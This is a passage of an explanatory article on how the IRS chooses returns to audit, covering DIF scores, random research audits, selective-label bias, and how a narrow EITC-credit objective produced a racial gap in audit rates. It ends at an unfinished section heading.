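# Algorithmic tax audit selection and what it shows about optimizing enforcement proxies

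## How tax agencies choose which returns to audit

In a tax audit, a tax agency checks whether a person or business has reported the right amount of tax. An official asks for records or explanations, compares them with the return, and recommends a change if they do not match. Agencies do not have enough staff to audit every return, so they have to choose. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received about 161 million individual returns for tax year 2021. By September 2025 it had opened audits on about 510,000 of them, or roughly one in 300, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Among people who reported incomes of $10 million or more, the share was about one in 15.

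Tax agencies in many countries choose which returns to audit using a risk score, a number that ranks each return by expected noncompliance. Agencies must decide what the score should predict and how to judge afterwards whether it worked. They usually choose something they can count, such as the tax an audit brings in or the share of audited returns found to be wrong. These measures are proxies, which are measurable quantities optimized in place of the actual goal. Agencies want people to pay what they owe and be treated fairly, but neither can be measured from a single audit file.

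### What happens in an audit

Most American audits happen by mail. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, 81% of them by mail and the rest in the field, which generally means that an examiner meets the taxpayer in person. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in a mail audit, the IRS writes to ask for proof of a small number of items and generally disallows them if no answer arrives by the deadline. If the audit comes before the refund, the IRS holds the refund until the audit closes, so a taxpayer who never replies usually loses the benefit claimed. Mail audits are much cheaper to run than field audits, but they also tend to find less. Among individuals in fiscal 2025, the average recommended increase in tax was about $19,000 by mail and $79,000 in the field. However, the IRS uses the two methods for different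 kinds of returns, so these averages are a poor guide to which is better at finding evasion.

An adjustment is the change in tax owed that an audit recommends. It records the examiner's conclusion, which may differ from the tax actually owed. Taxpayers contested $12.6 billion of the $26.8 billion in additional tax that examiners recommended in fiscal 2025. An adjustment can also lower the tax owed, and 16,158 audits that year ended in refunds. After a mail audit, an adjustment may reflect a false claim or only a letter that the taxpayer did not understand. Elzayn and colleagues point out that lower-income households may have particular trouble understanding the notice or obtaining the documents.

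Nearly all audits are operational audits, which an agency opens because the return looks likely to be wrong. Research audits examine returns drawn at random to measure compliance in the whole population; the IRS program selects roughly 15,000 returns a year. They go through a return almost line by line, whereas operational audits concentrate on particular issues. Random selection makes the results informative about taxpayers who weren't audited, but it also burdens many people who did nothing wrong.

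### Picking K returns out of N

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to write selection down as a formal problem. Suppose N returns arrive in a year and the staff can audit K of them. Each return *i* comes with a set of reported figures *xᵢ* (the researchers used 500 variables per return). Auditing it yields a reward *rᵢ*, which they define as the adjustment recorded after the audit. Nobody knows *rᵢ* in advance, so the agency fits a model *f* to the results of earlier audits and computes a predicted adjustment for every return:

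r̂ᵢ = f(xᵢ)

In the simplest version, it then chooses the set S of K returns with the largest predicted total:

maximize Σ r̂ᵢ over all *i* in S, where S contains exactly K returns

The computer can solve this simply by sorting the returns by r̂ and taking the top K. The hard parts are deciding what *r* should stand for and finding past audits that support a sound estimate of it. A selection algorithm's objective is the quantity its designers build it to predict and maximize, and choosing that quantity is not a statistical question. Elzayn and colleagues describe selection as partly a prediction exercise and partly a policy decision about which kind of underreporting to pursue.

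In practice, the IRS runs many audit programs side by side, each with its own criteria, ranging from simple rules to manual review to model scores. Some audits also take longer than others, so a manager short of staff might sensibly rank returns by expected adjustment per hour of work. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, examined the newer models in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). One of them replaced staff who read individual returns to classify them for audit. IRS managers moved 14 of those people to audit work and stated the benefit as the additional assessments the extra audits could produce, which they estimated at $26.1 million a year.

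### What agencies count and what they want

Detected evasion is the tax that auditors conclude is owed, and recovered evasion is the part of it that people pay. Examiners recommended $26.8 billion in tax in fiscal 2025. Audits brought in about $6.5 billion that year, down from roughly $10 billion the year before, as The Fiscal Times reported in *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). The ratio of these figures is not a true recovery rate, since money that arrives in one year may come from audits that closed in an earlier one. The two measures also do not move together. Recommended tax fell by about a sixth between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, while revenue from audits rose 41% and then fell 35%, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

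The no-change rate is the share of audits that end without any change to the tax owed. TIGTA describes it as a key metric for judging selection, on the reasoning that a no-change audit wastes an examiner's time and bothers somebody who had complied. For tax year 2021 it stood at 13% of closed individual audits. For partnerships it was 89%, which seems damning until one asks why. Many large partnerships consist of tiers of other partnerships with thousands of partners between them, and TIGTA attributes their high no-change rate partly to the difficulty of tracing transactions through the tiers. So a no-change result can mean that the return was right, or that the examiner could not find what was wrong with it. (The rates for recent years may also come down, because audits that find nothing tend to close first.)

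Agencies that automate their checks sometimes report a cruder figure, the number of cases the system has flagged. This is the easiest measure to produce, because no one has to check whether the flags were correct.

The IRS's primary objective in selecting returns is "to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance on the part of taxpayers," according to its *Servicewide Policy Statements* (2026). Under the same policy, which does not mention revenue, staff are to select enough returns of every class to give all taxpayers equitable consideration, use statistics on the probability of substantial error, and spend examiners' time efficiently.

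The closest measure of that purpose is the tax gap, the difference between the tax owed and the tax paid voluntarily and on time. The IRS (2024) most recently projected a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. Barry Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that about $90 billion of this will eventually be paid, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. Underreporting on returns filed on time accounts for $539 billion of the gross gap. EconoTimes reported in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* that the IRS has delayed the update due in fall 2025 and that the 2022 estimate was still the latest in November 2026.

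Audit results are small compared with the tax gap. Americans paid 85% of the roughly $4.6 trillion in tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. One percentage point of voluntary compliance is therefore worth about $46 billion a year, well above all the additional tax that examiners recommended in fiscal 2025, even before subtracting amounts lost to disputes or defaults. If the choice of audits changes voluntary compliance even slightly, that effect could outweigh the adjustments themselves. But the tax gap is nearly useless for day-to-day selection, so agencies understandably rely on proxies. The 2022 projection rests on a sample of audits for tax years 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to fit later filing patterns, and nobody could trace a movement in it to one change in a scoring model.

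### Where proxy and purpose separate

The two can differ because the model may predict the wrong quantity, because the agency learns the truth only about the returns it audits, and because taxpayers react to what the agency does. A hypothetical return can illustrate all three problems. A self-employed house painter makes a profit of $80,000 in a year but leaves $35,000 of cash jobs off his return, which understates his tax by $9,000. He also claims a $1,000 credit for a nephew who did not live with him long enough to qualify. A complete audit would produce an adjustment of $10,000.

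Most of the difficulty comes from income like the painter's. Employers report wages to the IRS, and taxpayers report them with 99% accuracy, according to Johnson. The misreporting rate is about 55% for income with little or no such outside reporting.

The painter's rank depends on what the model predicts. A perfectly accurate model of overclaimed credits would score his return at $1,000, and a perfectly accurate model of total underreported tax would score it at $10,000. A model of whether a return contains any error would score him the same as someone who was off by $50. If he has already spent the money and can pay only $4,000, a model of recovered tax would score his return at $4,000. Suppose the lowest score among this year's K audited returns is $2,500. The agency would then audit the painter if it ranked returns by total underreported tax, but not if it ranked them by overclaimed credits.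 More data and better statistics would not resolve this difference, because each model already predicts its own target accurately. None of the models predicts how an audit would affect what the painter and others like him pay in later years, which is the selection criterion in the policy statement.

Suppose the agency ranks returns by overclaimed credits and doesn't audit him. His $10,000 then appears nowhere in its data. Entering his return as a zero would be a mistake, because the agency has no result for it, just as it has none for more than 99% of individual returns. This is the selective labels problem, in which the agency knows the truth about a return only if someone chose to audit it. If examiners seldom audited painters' returns in earlier years, a model fitted to their files will contain little evidence that painters hide cash. The model will give painters low scores, and the agency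 will send its examiners elsewhere. This creates a feedback loop in which past selections produce the data used to justify later ones.

Auditing the painter does not necessarily fix this. If an examiner writes to him only about the nephew and disallows the credit, the file will show an adjustment of $1,000. A model later trained on that file will learn to treat him as a small case. A random, line-by-line audit does better on both counts, although even research audits miss some income. In simulations on IRS research data, Henderson and colleagues found that always picking the returns with the highest predicted adjustments produced substantially biased estimates of noncompliance in the population. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

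Some of the newer IRS models do not use past audit results. They flag returns with unusual combinations of entries compared with other returns from the same year. This avoids the problem of missing labels, but an unusual return is not always wrong. TIGTA found in 2025 that the IRS had no established process for checking whether these models did better than the methods they replaced. It recommended using audit results to monitor and refine the models. This is sound advice, but if those results come only from returns that a model picked, the selective labels problem recurs.

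The last separation begins once the painter knows that someone is checking. After a full audit, he may start to report his cash jobs. Deterrence is the extra tax people pay because they have faced an audit or might face one, and it is nearly the whole purpose of auditing. But he may instead report more income and inflate his van expenses until his profit looks ordinary. This is gaming, which means changing what one reports to pass the check without becoming compliant. Because of this risk, the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential and limited what Elzayn and colleagues could publish about them.

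The usual measures capture these reactions poorly. If the IRS audits the painter again and makes no adjustment, the case counts against the selection model as a no-change, whether he has become honest or has hidden his income well enough to fool the examiner. The measures also leave out other painters in town who began declaring their cash after hearing about his audit, and people who stop claiming a credit they are entitled to because an audit once froze their refund for months.

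Much like tax agencies, people who set objectives for AI systems optimize a score they can compute, learn the true quality of only the outputs that someone checks, and deal with people who adapt to the system. Tax agencies have decades of experience with these problems, and because some of them also audit at random, their records can be used to estimate the dollar size of errors that are usually hard to measure.

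## The United States: a risk score trained on random audits

Since 1971, the IRS has ranked individual returns with a score called the Discriminant Function (DIF). It fits the formula for the score to audits of randomly chosen returns, which partly solves the selective labels problem. DIF accounted for 45% of the roughly one million field audits of individual returns that the IRS's small-business division closed between fiscal years 2014 and 2018, according to TIGTA's *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020). The IRS was still using DIF in 2025, when TIGTA reviewed the newer models.

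Before DIF, hundreds of the IRS's most experienced examiners sorted through millions of returns by hand each year. The examiners could not get through them all, they applied different standards, and the work kept them from doing audits. In 1963 the IRS programmed a computer with their criteria, but it flagged far more returns than the staff could examine. Hiniker, in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, describes a later version that ranked returns by how many criteria they met. This was an improvement, but it wrongly treated every criterion as independent and equally informative.

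Better data came from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP), in which examiners audited every line of randomly selected returns. The IRS ran the program every three years for individuals, mainly to monitor compliance. It also gave the agency a large set of correct and incorrect returns that examiners had not chosen themselves.

### From audited returns to a score

The statistician R. A. Fisher developed discriminant analysis in the 1930s to determine which of two groups something belongs to, given several measurements of it. Hiniker, who worked at the IRS, explains how the agency adapted it.

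The IRS divides returns into classes by income and by whether they include business or farm income, and it builds a separate formula for each class. Within a class, it separates the audited returns whose tax rose by a large amount from those whose tax changed little or not at all. The original developers left out returns with medium increases. They also left out returns on which the taxpayer had overpaid, because these had no consistent profile. Administrators later found it politically unacceptable to leave out overpayments, so the IRS began to group returns by the size of the change in either direction. Hiniker expected this to make the formula somewhat less efficient.

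The IRS next compares how often an entry appears in each group. In Hiniker's hypothetical example, 20% of the returns with large increases show between $201 and $225 on a certain line, compared with 8% of those with little or no change. The ratio is 20/8, or 2.5. An amount above $450 appears on 1% of the first group and 5% of the second, for a ratio of 0.2. The IRS replaces the dollar amount with this ratio, using around ten ranges for each line. This method can handle very uneven distributions of income and works equally well for information that isn't a number, such as the region where someone filed.

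Adding up the ratios would already produce a reasonable score. However, some entries carry much the same information. If people who claim high mileage also tend to claim high repair costs, a simple sum counts the same evidence twice. Discriminant analysis deals with this by giving each entry a weight:

Z = λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + … + λₙXₙ

Here *Z* is the return's score, each *X* is the ratio for one entry, and each λ is a weight. In the standard version of the method, the weights are

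λ = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where *m₁* and *m₂* list the average ratios in the two groups, and *S* is a matrix that records how much the entries vary, separately and together, within the groups. An entry gets a large weight if its average differs a lot between the groups compared with its ordinary variation, after allowing for overlap with the other entries. The IRS then removed the least useful entries one at a time, which generally left 10 to 15 in the formula. If the line in Hiniker's example has a weight of 2.0, an amount between $201 and $225 adds 5 points to the score and an amount above $450 adds 0.4.

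Most returns are fairly easy to recognize as low-risk, and they dominate the calculation because there are so many of them. But the IRS needs a good ranking only among the highest scores, since it can audit only those returns. It therefore discarded roughly the lower half of the scored returns and fitted a second formula to the rest, which made the ranking at the top 10–15% more accurate. To test the result, the IRS used DIF and the older methods to select returns from the same 13,000, then audited every return selected by any method. DIF was the best at finding large changes in tax.

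A DIF score measures how closely a return resembles those that turned out to be badly wrong. It isn't a prediction in dollars, although Hiniker reports that the two are highly correlated.

### Why the sample has to be random

The accuracy of the ratios depends on the sample they come from. Suppose tradespeople file 10,000 returns, of which 1,000 are seriously wrong. Large van expenses appear on 300 of the wrong returns (30%) and 900 of the 9,000 correct ones (10%). The true ratio is 3, so large van expenses are a warning sign. In a random sample of one return in ten, they would appear, on average, on 30 of 100 wrong returns and 90 of 900 correct ones, which gives the same ratio.

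Now suppose that examiners choose the returns instead. They audit half of those with large van expenses, which gives 150 wrong returns and 450 correct ones. Among the rest, they audit only people they have received tips about. Most of the tips are right, so 350 of these returns are wrong and 50 are correct. The agency now has 500 returns of each kind. Large van expenses appear on 30% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones, so the ratio is one third. A formula fitted to these audits would treat large van expenses as a sign that a return is correct.

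Every audit in this example was accurate, so the error came entirely from selection, and more audits selected the same way would not remove it. A statistician with only the returns and the audit results could not correct for the tips, because they do not appear on the returns. Random selection avoids the problem because the chance of an audit does not depend on what the examiners know or suspect.

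Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS also keeps operational audits out of the data it uses to estimate DIF. This breaks the feedback loop between DIF scores and the data used to estimate them. If DIF gives painters low scores and examiners stop auditing them, the next random sample will still include some painters.

### The end of TCMP and the shrinking of its successor

TCMP ended in the 1990s. The IRS had planned its most comprehensive round yet, covering about 153,000 individuals and businesses, according to *Tax Compliance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In October 1995 the IRS postponed the round indefinitely, citing its budget. Members of Congress, taxpayer groups and paid preparers had also pressed the IRS to cancel it, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996).

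The IRS had last measured compliance using returns from 1988. By 2002 it was concerned that its targeting had worsened and that it was auditing compliant people unnecessarily, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002). It then started the National Research Program (NRP), whose first sample came from tax year 2001.

The NRP uses stratified sampling. The IRS divides taxpayers into groups by income, self-employment and the credits they claim, and draws returns at random within each group. It can then sample small but important groups more heavily and correct for this with weights. Suppose it audits 100 of 10,000 high-income returns and finds an average of $20,000 in unpaid tax, and audits 1,000 of 10 million other returns and finds an average of $500. The unweighted average over the 1,100 audits is about $2,270. But each high-income audit represents 100 returns and each of the others represents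 10,000, so the correct estimate for all returns is the weighted average, about $520.

Such thorough audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut the sample far below the roughly 15,000 returns a year of the program's earlier form. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the sample for each year:

| Tax year | Returns sampled | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 45,000 | at random within groups |
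| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | at random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | limited to cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | at random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | half by the traditional method, half with machine-learning models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | at random within groups that the models helped define |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 as in 2020, plus 2,500 with a high chance of a large tax change |

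The last row matters more than the fall in numbers. The 1,500 returns are still a random sample, because every return has some chance of selection, but the IRS picked the other 2,500 because its models predicted a large adjustment. If it fits future scoring formulas to both sets without correcting for how it chose them, it will bring back the selection bias that DIF was designed to avoid. Officials told GAO that they were also looking at ways to combine NRP audits with operational ones to make up for the small sample. That could work, but only if the IRS has a good model of how it selected the operational audits, which the van example shows can be hard to build.

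Smaller samples also leave less information about particular groups. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low-income workers, but the redesigned samples have included fewer than 500 a year.

GAO's counts end with tax year 2021, when officials expected the sample to stay at about 4,000. The IRS lost roughly 27% of its staff in the 2025 cuts, The Fiscal Times reported. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff. Officials there warned that fewer audits could leave the agency without enough data to train new models or retrain old ones.

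The program seems to have continued. In August 2025 the IRS finalized a memo on its annual NRP sampling approach, according to the updates that accompany GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). But officials had said in May that work on a process for validating the sampling models was on hold because of competing priorities. DIF depends on NRP data, and IRS researchers had told TIGTA by 2020 that problems with the NRP could degrade DIF.

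### The burden on honest taxpayers

Critics have long complained that random audits put people through a thorough examination without any suspicion of wrongdoing. GAO replied in the 1990s that TCMP reduced the total burden on taxpayers to the extent that it spared compliant people other audits. GAO also wrote in *Taxpayer Compliance Measurement* that it knew of no other data that would let the IRS target audits as effectively.

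The reply is right in principle, but whether it holds in practice depends on the numbers. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2018, the IRS closed about 91,000 DIF audits a year. Suppose that half of 15,000 random audits fall on compliant people. To make up for those 7,500 audits within a year, the random data would have to lower the no-change rate of DIF audits by about 8 percentage points. That is a large improvement, though perhaps a realistic one if the alternative is a formula based on badly selected data. With a sample of 4,000, the rate would have to fall by only about 2 points.

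For those years, TIGTA reported an average assessment of $15,185 for DIF audits and $5,952 for NRP audits. Replacing 15,000 DIF audits with random ones would therefore cost around $140 million a year in assessments, or somewhat more because line-by-line audits take longer. DIF audits produced about $1.4 billion a year, so the random audits would pay for themselves if they raised the yield of DIF audits by roughly a tenth, even without counting the value of the tax gap estimates that also rely on random audits.

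Neither calculation will satisfy someone who filed an honest return and then spent weeks finding receipts for every line, because the benefit goes to other people, who will never know they avoided an audit.

### What the examiners miss

Random selection ensures that the sample represents the population, but examiners can still miss some of the unreported income on the returns they audit.

Examiners miss some unreported income, and the IRS adjusts its tax gap estimates for this using detection controlled estimation. Some examiners consistently find more than others on similar returns. If one finds an average of $4,000 and another finds $2,000, and nothing else explains the difference, the second is probably missing about half. The IRS estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return and raises the totals to match. The method generally needs at least 15 audits by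 the same examiner involving the same type of income, which is harder to obtain from a sample of 4,000.

According to GAO, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported in tax years 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half of the official figure is therefore tax on income that no examiner found. For sole proprietors, such as the house painter, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

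The method can err in both directions. If even the examiners who find the most miss a certain kind of evasion, the estimate is too low. If those examiners are sometimes wrong about what they find, the method scales up their mistakes and the estimate is too high. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know which error was larger, and that they could not check by sending a second examiner because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. The IRS has been developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in a tax gap publication in summer 2026, but the publication was delayed and had not appeared by November.

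The error is probably worst among the very rich. In one pilot, the IRS had both its regular NRP examiners and its specialists in wealthy taxpayers review returns with more than $30 million of income. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. Comparing regular examiners with each other won't reveal issues that only the specialists find.

In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), John Guyton, Patrick Langetieg, Daniel Reck, Max Risch and Gabriel Zucman tried to measure the evasion that random audits miss. They compared random audits with operational audits and with data from targeted enforcement, including enforcement against offshore accounts. Random audits had missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses, such as partnerships, that pass their income on to their owners. After correcting for this, they estimated that unreported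 income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half to more than 20% in the top 1%. About 6 percentage points of the figure for the top 1% came from sophisticated evasion that random audits do not detect. They suggest that hiding income well has a fixed cost, which is worth paying for people with a lot to hide and a relatively high chance of being audited.

Other economists dispute how much of the missing income belongs at the top. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States*, assign much less unreported income to the top 1% than Zucman does in his work with Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez. Part of the difficulty is that people who hide income look poorer than they are. About 1.9 million taxpayers a year reported losses or no income in 2014 and 2015, and GAO calculates that random audits would have moved 37% of them into a higher income group, sometimes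 a much higher one. How concentrated evasion looks at the top therefore depends on whether researchers rank people by reported or corrected income. Undetected income is even harder to assign, because researchers have to assume whose it was.

Missed income distorts a risk score mainly when examiners miss a larger share of it on some returns than on others. If they found half of the unpaid tax on every return, the ranking would stay the same. But suppose they find 90% of the $10,000 that a shopkeeper owes and 40% of the $15,000 that a partner in an investment firm owes. They will record $9,000 for the shopkeeper and $6,000 for the partner, and a formula fitted to many such cases will wrongly rank the shopkeeper higher. A larger random sample would only make the IRS more confident in that ranking. To correct it, the agency would need examiners who can find what the partner is hiding.

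## Audits of low-income credit claimants: a narrow target and a racial gap

The evasion that random audits are known to miss is mostly by people with the highest incomes, so these audits are a fairly good guide to the returns of low-income families. To study how the IRS chooses which of these families to audit, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits, along with 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and the roughly 780,000 operational audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, but they estimate that it audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap came from the IRS's choice of which kind of error to look for.

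Most of the gap involves the EITC. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out whatever is left after the credit cancels the tax. Someone who owes $500 and qualifies for a $3,000 credit receives $2,500. About 31 million households benefit, at a cost of $64 billion a year, which makes the EITC the largest cash safety net program in the United States. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. A qualifying child must be related to the claimant, have lived with the claimant for more than half the year, and be under 19 (or under 24 and a full-time student). A tax return contains little evidence of whether the first two conditions are met.

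The IRS checks EITC claims with the Dependent Database, a program it introduced in 2001, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The program compares returns with birth records, custody decisions and prison records, then applies rules and risk scores. It selected about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014, and no examiner reviewed its choices first. The IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail, and about two thirds began before it had paid the refund.

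EITC returns have accounted for 40% or more of individual audits in recent years, although only about 19% of taxpayers claimed the credit in 2014. The imbalance dates to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for heavier enforcement.

### Estimating the gap without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, last name and neighborhood. The method starts with the share of the population that is Black and updates it with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds:

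odds(Black given name and place) = odds(Black) × R₁ × R₂ × R₃

Each *R* measures how much more common the first name, last name or neighborhood is among Black people than among others. Black people make up about 12% of the population, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. Suppose a first name is five times as common among Black people, the last name twice as common and the neighborhood three times as common. The odds rise thirtyfold, to about 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false, but the researchers got similar results from neighborhood alone.

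They then estimated the difference in audit rates in two ways. The first method divides each return between the groups, so that a return with an 80% probability counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to the relationship between the probability and the audit rate, and reads off its values at 0 and 1. Let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited the return, *B* be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, *b* be the estimated probability, and *D* be the true gap in audit rates. If the probabilities are accurate on average, the two methods give, in a large sample:

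D₁ = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

D₂ = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first estimate is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. This could happen because Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and unmarried claimants probably face more audits. The second estimate is too high if people with distinctively Black names or neighborhoods face more audits than others of the same race, perhaps because people with those names or neighborhoods are poorer. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

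To test this, the researchers matched tax returns to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held in the whole population and among EITC claimants. After reweighting the sample to resemble the country, the researchers found an actual gap in it of 1.28 percentage points, within the national bounds of 0.81 and 1.34 points.

At the lower bound, the audit rates are 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. At the upper bound, the ratio is 4.7. The researchers found comparable gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

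Between 70% and 73% of the racial gap in audit rates arises among EITC claimants, where the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.4 times that for others. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more. This breakdown depends on the method, and other reasonable methods put the share arising among claimants anywhere from 32% to 83%. The gap was largest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 percentage points.

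### Repeating the selection with a different target

Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but this does not explain the racial gap in audit rates among claimants. The researchers estimate that Black claimants were audited at higher rates than others who underreported similar amounts.

To find out what else might explain the racial gap, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing returns. To avoid the selective labels problem, they treated EITC returns from the random audits of 2010–2014 as the whole population, weighting each by the number of returns it represented. They ranked these returns by each method and "audited" from the top down until they reached the actual audit rate for EITC claimants, 1.45%. Examiners had already gone through every return, so the researchers knew what each simulated audit would find.

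They compared two objectives: overclaimed refundable credits (the EITC and two others, for children and for college costs) and underreported tax from any source. For each objective, they ranked returns once by a machine-learning model's predictions, which used largely the same information as the IRS, and once by the true amounts. No agency could use the true amounts, but ranking by them shows what would happen if prediction were perfect.

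| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |

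These rates come from the method that tends to understate the gap. About 20% of EITC claimants are Black, according to IRS figures in the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). The actual audit rates therefore imply that Black taxpayers received around 42% of audits of EITC claimants. They would have received about 6% if the IRS had ranked returns by predicted total underreporting.

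The gap changes sign because the two objectives favor different kinds of error. A credit has a maximum, so a false claim for a child can be worth only a few thousand dollars, while the tax owed on hidden business income has no such limit. Some people earn well above the EITC threshold but hide enough income to appear to qualify. An audit of the credit alone finds only part of what they owe, as with the house painter.

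Among the returns with the largest true credit overclaims, 80% wrongly claimed a dependent and 27% underreported business income. Among those with the largest true total underreporting, the figures were 27% and 86%. The average adjustment was $9,595 in the first group and $22,578 in the second.

The two errors also differ by race. Examiners removed a dependent from an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues point to marriage rates and the credit's rules, though they do not try to explain the difference. A married person can claim a stepchild, while someone who lives with a partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if he helps to support that child. Black Americans are less likely to be married, so this rule probably affects them more often. By contrast, about 1.0% of Black claimants were in the top tenth of business-income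 underreporters, compared with 2.0% of other claimants.

The actual IRS formulas are confidential, so the researchers had to infer that the narrow objective caused the real gap. According to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits. The simulated credit model produced nearly the same gap as the IRS did. Among all EITC claimants, actual audits followed predicted credit overclaims closely and predicted total underreporting much less closely. This is good evidence about the objective, though weaker than a test in which the IRS changes the target and observes the result.

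### Whether low costs justified the narrow target

A defender of the IRS could reply that mail audits of credits are cheap. Examiner time cost an average of $369.70 for an EITC return with more than $25,000 in gross business receipts, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Selecting returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted credit overclaims would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business receipts from 3% to 93%. The table below shows annual costs and yields at the actual audit rate, and its last column subtracts cost from detected tax.

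| How returns are selected | Examiner cost | Tax detected | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | $13 million | $2,299 million | $2,286 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | $134 million | $4,109 million | $3,975 million |
| True credit overclaims | $23 million | $3,976 million | $3,953 million |
| True total underreporting | $99 million | $8,855 million | $8,756 million |

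Audits under the broader target cost ten times as much but still detect about $1.7 billion more after costs. That is a reason to choose the broader target only if the IRS can get the extra $121 million. Audits under the narrow target detect about $177 per dollar of examiner time, compared with $31 under the broad one. With only $13 million to spend, the IRS could do about a tenth as many of the more expensive audits. They would have to average nearly $60,000 each to match the narrow target, and the simulated average was about $10,000. The highest-ranked returns would yield more than that average, but probably not six times as much.

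A manager with a fixed budget therefore has a good reason to audit mostly simple returns, but this does not explain why the IRS should rank them by credit overclaims alone. Elzayn and colleagues also ran the simulation with the share of business returns held at its actual level. Ranking by total underreporting then selected more Black taxpayers than it did without this limit, but the gap remained smaller than under the credit ranking or actual IRS selection. With more money, the IRS would detect around $15 for every extra dollar spent, up to the first $121 million, so those who set the budget seem to have made it too small.

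The $23.09 figure is also probably too low, because it covers only the examiners who deal directly with a case and leaves out appeals, collection and overhead. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the average EITC audit at five hours, which $23.09 would cover only at a wage of less than $5 an hour. The researchers repeated their comparison with the much higher costs of line-by-line research audits, $263.51 and $1,110.90 per return. The narrow target then costs $113 million and the broad one $408 million, but the broad target still nets about $1.5 billion more. None of these figures includes the taxpayer's costs. Elzayn and colleagues use an estimate that a mail audit takes the taxpayer 30 hours and costs $643 in time and expenses.

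A better argument for the narrow target is that the yields above measure the tax detected, not the tax collected. When an audit begins before the refund is paid, the IRS already holds the money, but it has to collect tax on hidden income later, from someone who may have spent it. The researchers did not model this difference. If the IRS kept every dollar of the credits it disallowed, it would have to collect about 59% of the tax detected under the broad target to match the narrow one, and it might well fall short. But money withheld from someone who was entitled to it should not count as a gain, and the cheapest audits are those in which the claimant never answers the letter.

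The IRS also has a duty to reduce improper payments, which include fraud and honest mistakes. The EITC's improper payment rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. If reducing these payments were the only goal, the narrow target would work better. In the simulation, audits selected using the narrow target found an average of $5,144 in overclaimed credits per return, compared with $2,174 for the broad target. But they found only about $800 in other underreported tax, compared with about $8,000. By switching to the broad target, the IRS would give up roughly $3,000 in overclaimed credits per audit to find $7,200 more in other underreported tax.

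Federal rules require agencies to measure improper payments, which effectively sets a minimum for research audits of EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues point out that these rules do not directly restrict the number of operational audits, and that Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other noncompliance. However, the Treasury committee reports that Congress, GAO and TIGTA all pushed for more EITC audits in response to reports on improper payments, and that this pressure influenced how IRS staff set up the algorithms. The EITC's published error rate, which has no published equivalent for occupations such as painting, had in effect become an objective for the whole system of low-income audits.

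### How much came from the prediction model

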